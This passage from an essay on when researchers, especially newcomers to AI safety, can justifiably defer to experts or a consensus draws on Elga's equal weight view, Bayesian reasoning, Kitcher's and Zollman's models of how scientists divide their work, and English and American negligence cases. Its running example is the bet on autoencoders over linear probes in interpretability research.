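If the follower would support anything the leader supports, the probability of support is 1 whether the method is good or bad, and the odds that it is good stay the same. If the follower instead examines the leader's proposals and would support 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, the ratio is 1.5, so the follower's support adds some evidence despite the leader's heavy influence. Endorsers don't have to be completely independent, as long as they would sometimes reject a bad method that the leader had backed.

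### How far to defer

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to the adviser's judgement, meaning how the adviser forms opinions from that information. Someone who defers on both counts treats the adviser as what Elga calls an expert:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

H is a claim, P gives the follower's probabilities and P′ gives the adviser's. If a weather forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, the follower thinks so too.

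The follower may know something that the adviser does not. In Elga's example, the follower has been secretly seeding the clouds. They should then adopt the probability that the forecaster would have if she knew about it. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a guru:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

A follower may have evidence that the laboratory lacks. Suppose a laboratory thinks its method has a 60% chance of working on a new kind of model. A follower tries it on a small problem and it fails. Such a failure has a 30% chance of happening if the method works on these models and a 70% chance if it does not. The odds that the method works therefore fall from 3:2 to 9:14, or about 39%. Even a follower who trusts the laboratory's judgement completely should lower their estimate to 39%, because the laboratory itself would have used this evidence.

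Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster said that it would rain eggplants, her listeners should conclude that something was wrong with her. People should also doubt their own ability to pick good advisers.

For less extreme cases, Elga defends the equal weight view. Suppose two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races disagree about which horse won. Each should think the other is equally likely to be right. If one of them could be 70% confident of being right in every such disagreement, then after many disagreements that person would have strong evidence of being the better judge, without ever learning who had won a race. Elga considers this absurd. After a disagreement, a person's confidence should match the chance they would have given themselves beforehand of being right if the two disagreed, which is 50% against an equal and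 less against someone better informed.

That expectation can depend on how the disagreement arose. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can be confident that the second is wrong, because before doing the sum they would have expected an absurd answer to be a mistake.

A newcomer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop deferring. Suppose they expect a laboratory to be right in 85% of their disagreements about its methods, but in only 40% of those where they have run a careful comparison and the laboratory has not. If the method loses such a comparison, they can trust their own result without thinking they are cleverer than the laboratory.

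Elga argues that people can accept the equal weight view and still keep their opinions on controversial issues, because those who disagree about one such issue usually disagree about many related ones too, and so do not regard each other as equally reliable. But the members of a research community could use the same reasoning to dismiss their critics.

### Modesty and deference to one's own group

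Advocates of epistemic modesty go further and hold that, on most questions, people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts and equally capable people would support. A person's own view should count as just one opinion among many.

The main argument for following a consensus is symmetry. Suppose two equally capable people have discussed all their evidence about a method, and one still gives it an 80% chance of success while the other gives it 40%. An outsider with no other information would choose 60%. Both people know everything the outsider knows about their abilities, so neither has a good reason to favour their own number. Averaging many people's estimates also cancels some of their errors.

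This argument depends on both people having the same evidence. If they don't, averaging can go badly wrong. Suppose two researchers both start by giving a method a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One runs a trial that multiplies the odds by 9, raising the chance to 50%. The other runs a separate trial that multiplies them by 3, raising it to 25%. The average is 37.5%, but both trials were evidence for the method. Together they multiply the original odds by 27, so the right answer is 3 to 1, or 75%. To combine their opinions properly, the researchers need to know each other's starting odds and trial results.

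It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives might have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists who knew about nuclear fission would have disagreed. An interpretability researcher may know most about autoencoders, but a statistician may know more about how often complicated methods perform worse than simple classifiers. Deciding which expert to follow requires some understanding of the question.

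Modesty can also harm the group, because the consensus would never improve if everyone adopted it and nobody investigated. Many advocates of modesty therefore want people to form and report their own estimates but rely on the consensus for important decisions.

Deferring to one's own community is more suspect, since members of almost every community think their own community reasons unusually well. Outsiders' doubts are also evidence, even if the outsiders have not studied the arguments, because they remain unconvinced despite seeing that the members are confident.

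A member's best reason for trusting the community is knowing how it reached its view. Suppose half of all laboratory directors initially give a new method a 20% chance of success and half give it 50%. After they all investigate, about one in ten has found strong evidence that would raise 20% to 50%, while about eight in ten have learnt nothing useful. If an outsider then meets a director who says 50%, that director is about eight times as likely to have started at 50% and learnt nothing as to have started at 20% and found strong evidence. The outsider should therefore hardly change their mind about the method, but a colleague who remembers that the director started at 20% should change theirs a great deal.

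Google DeepMind's change of mind about autoencoders was especially informative, but support for a method is weak evidence if it comes from people who were enthusiastic before they saw any results. A newcomer can often find out from old posts and papers whether supporters were enthusiastic before the results came in.

### What followers miss

*Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) describes how deference affects the follower and the group, even if the leader has good judgment. A person who adopts a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it does not know how to act on it in detail or what should change their mind. They also have less incentive to look for information, because they expect to defer regardless of what they find.

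When linear probes outperformed autoencoders, the result mattered more to researchers who hoped for a complete account of a model than to those who wanted a rough one. A follower who knew only that a respected laboratory supported autoencoders could not tell how serious the result was, and might have given up too soon or continued for too long.

Benson-Tilsen adds that followers often infer a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions. They can easily get this wrong, particularly if the leader is acting partly for publicity. A laboratory might publish on a method because the results are easy to explain, and readers might conclude that it considers the method its most promising. When funding is based on deference, people can also attract money through hype or fraud.

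The essay does not measure how common these problems are. One commenter replied that delegating one's beliefs has large benefits, at least when people choose mainstream thinkers over contrarians. Another suggested, as a compromise, that researchers who want to make discoveries should treat a surprising view from someone they trust as a reason to investigate, and not adopt it until they have.

Some philosophers argue that experts have a special reason to think for themselves, because laypeople rely on their agreement. A consensus of a hundred experts is much stronger evidence for everyone else if each of them has examined the question than if ninety have deferred to the other ten, even if each of the ninety was being sensible. An expert can still privately believe that the majority is probably right, but in their research they should work from the conclusion that their own assessment supports.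 Newcomers take on some of this responsibility once other people start to count them among a method's supporters.

Experts may find this independence hard to keep. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists need shared methods, data and training to understand and trust one another's work. But the more they share, the less independent their findings are. Two groups that use the same software and assumptions may get the same result because they share a mistake, yet the agreement makes them more certain.

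Duede and Evans give an example from AI. Early researchers had success with symbolic systems, programs that apply explicit rules to problems such as chess and theorem proving. This success drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. But Duede and Evans point out that early computers lacked the power, storage and data that neural networks needed. Choosing symbolic systems early on could therefore have been reasonable, even though neural networks eventually did better.

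Duede and Evans also cite research on eminent life scientists who died young. After a scientist's death, their collaborators contributed less to the field and outsiders contributed more. The outsiders' work tended to use different approaches and attract many citations. This suggests that a prominent scientist can unintentionally keep new ideas out of a field, though it does not show that the scientist's approach was wrong.

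### Knowing which steps are on trust

A newcomer who can't verify every step of the argument for a research project can still identify the steps they haven't verified. Similarly, mathematicians who use Lean, a program that checks proofs, can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will check the rest of the proof as if that step were complete. The "sorry" stays in the proof to mark what they still have to prove.

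Here is how a newcomer might have set out the case for working on autoencoders in early 2024.

| Step in the argument | What the newcomer was relying on |
|---|---|
| Models represent concepts as directions | Published research, taken on trust |
| Autoencoders find many of these directions | Examples from two teams, read but not reproduced |
| The method will work on large models | A hope, since nobody had published a convincing test |
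| Its features will be more useful for safety than simpler methods | A hope, since nobody had published a fair comparison |
| A newcomer can make a useful contribution | A mentor's opinion |

Listing the steps like this separates those an expert had checked from those nobody had. It is sensible to rely on an expert for the checked steps. The unchecked steps are the uncertain part of the bet, and a laboratory's reputation can't remove that uncertainty.

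A newcomer to AI safety may reasonably begin with a mentor's views and replace them gradually. Some newcomers have taken the advice to think for themselves to mean that they must settle every major question before they start, which is unrealistic because it can take a whole PhD to develop well-founded views on one narrow subject. People also learn by doing research and talking to those who disagree. A newcomer who borrows a mentor's views still needs to learn the reasons for them fairly soon, because a research project involves many small decisions that the mentor will not be there to make.

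### Believing in a method and working on it

Even if a consensus correctly identifies the most promising method, the next researcher shouldn't necessarily work on it. In a 1990 paper on how scientists divide their labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community may be more likely to solve a problem if some members pursue an approach that every member considers less promising.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. If n researchers work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method B. The two outcomes are independent, and the field needs only one success.

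| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

A is twice as promising as B for any given number of researchers, but the tenth person to join A adds only 0.0006 to the chance of success. The same person would add about 0.06, a hundred times as much, by starting work on B. So "everyone agreed that it was the best method" is a poor reason to be the tenth person working on A.

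Kitcher also argued that ambition can help spread researchers across methods. Suppose those who work on a successful method share the credit for it equally. With seven people on A and three on B, each person on A can expect 0.595 / 7, or 0.085, of the credit, and each person on B can expect 0.0875. Anyone who switched would expect less, so nobody has a reason to switch. Researchers pursuing their own interests therefore reach almost the best possible division. If they all chose the method that experts rated highest, they would all work on A.

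The result depends on the assumptions. If a method needs eight people before it produces anything, spreading researchers across methods could leave it with too few. If B would fail for the same reasons as A, working on both adds little protection. A newcomer might also contribute more to a crowded method with a good mentor than to a neglected one with no mentor. But in each case the newcomer could state the reason for joining the crowd, and other people could examine it.

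A field may also abandon a good method too early. Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who try whichever of two methods looks better and share their results with their neighbours in a network. Groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method. In well-connected groups, a few unlucky early results could lead everyone to drop that method, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake.

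Suppose an established method is known to succeed 50% of the time and a new one actually succeeds 55% of the time. In ten trials, the new method has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, which would make it look worse. If everyone sees those results and stops testing the new method, the field will keep using the worse one.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later ran Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions and found that fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the group was small, the data were limited or the two methods were almost equally good. This is because misleading results are rarer when the problem is easier. In the calculation above, 100 trials would lower the chance that the new method looks worse to about 13%. If the new method succeeded 80% of the time, even ten trials would mislead people less than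 1% of the time.

Limiting communication would therefore be a poor general rule for alignment research. Zollman's work better supports keeping a few people on a method after weak or ambiguous negative results. Those people can defend their choice without believing the consensus is wrong, if they can explain what they hope to learn.

### Common practice in the law of negligence

Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably when most people in the same occupation would have done the same. In negligence cases, they judge the defendant by what a careful person could have known at the time, so their task is similar to judging a failed research bet.

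The best-known American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off the East Coast. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have led a careful master to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still found these owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

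English courts have given more weight to professional opinion. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors were divided about whether to use one. The jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, even if other doctors disagree.

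The House of Lords limited this rule in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that the experts who support a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits and reached a conclusion that stands up to logical analysis. Agreement among professionals therefore no longer decides a case by itself, although a court will rarely reject the opinion of genuine experts, and the defendant won in this case too.

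A researcher could make a similar defence by showing that informed people supported the method and had considered the obvious objections. Those people could be a serious minority of the field. But the defence would be much weaker if the whole field had neglected an easy precaution. A linear probe in 2024, much like a radio on a tug, was easy to get and could have given an early warning.

The comparison is limited because negligence law exists to compensate people harmed by others, while a failed research bet mostly wastes the time and money of those who made it. Alignment researchers also lack the long experience that doctors have with many treatments, so a professional consensus usually deserves more weight in medicine.

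English law also addresses inexperience. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby and asked a senior colleague to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the junior doctor to the standard of the post, with no allowance for inexperience, but decided that asking for the check had met that standard. It found the senior doctor negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on the separate question of whether the mistake had caused the baby's injury.

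### What a defence has to answer

These arguments suggest six questions for anyone who defends a bet that relied on other people's judgement. Newcomers could object that answering each one requires knowledge they have not had time to acquire.

A newcomer may know nothing about a bet except that a laboratory endorsed it. By Hardwig's standard, relying on that endorsement can be acceptable if they can name the claim they took on trust and say why they thought the laboratory had tested it. To do that, they need to read one paper carefully or ask a mentor which experiment supports the claim, which is far less work than becoming an expert.

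It is harder for newcomers to judge how independent a method's supporters are, because they may not know who trained whom. They can still ask supporters what they have tested themselves. If they can't ask, they can count all the supporters from one laboratory or mentoring programme as a single source. They may undervalue some real evidence this way, but they will avoid mistaking followers' agreement for independent tests.

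The objection can be strong when the question is whether an easy test was available, because someone new to a field may not know which simpler methods exist. Before Google DeepMind released its autoencoders in July 2024, a newcomer might also have needed months to train good ones. But they could always have asked a mentor what simple method theirs had to beat and whether anyone had made the comparison. If the mentor wrongly told them that there was no need, most of the blame belongs to the mentor, as it did to the senior doctor in *Wilsher*.

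How far a person can justifiably defer to a consensus depends on their role. Someone who spends three months learning to do research can rely heavily on a mentor, since the skills will be useful even if the method fails. A team leader who commits ten people's time has a duty to investigate further, and so does a grantmaker whose decisions many applicants will follow. In the discussion of *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on decision theory, said that being paid to do research created more of an obligation not to defer. By that standard, a newcomer on a stipend has some duty to investigate, but less than the people who designed the programme.

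Someone who follows a consensus needs no expertise to say that they are deferring. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen ranks open deference below original work but well above pretending to have worked something out. A newcomer who is challenged can refer the critic to the leader whose judgement they trusted, and that leader has a stronger duty to answer than the newcomer does. The main difficulty is social, since applicants may fear that admitting to deference will make them look weak beside rivals who hide it. Hiding it does not make the original bet less reasonable, but it misleads others about how much support the method has and makes a later defence of the bet harder to believe.

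A newcomer who follows a consensus may not know which results should make them abandon a method, but they can still decide what would make them trust its supporters less. Benson-Tilsen's examples include finding visible errors in an expert's main argument and learning that the expert has often made plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. The essay describes a good leader as a steward of other people's judgements, who holds control that those people can take back at any time. To learn what should count against the method itself, a newcomer can ask its supporters which result would change their minds. If they can't name one, the newcomer has less reason to rely on their confidence.
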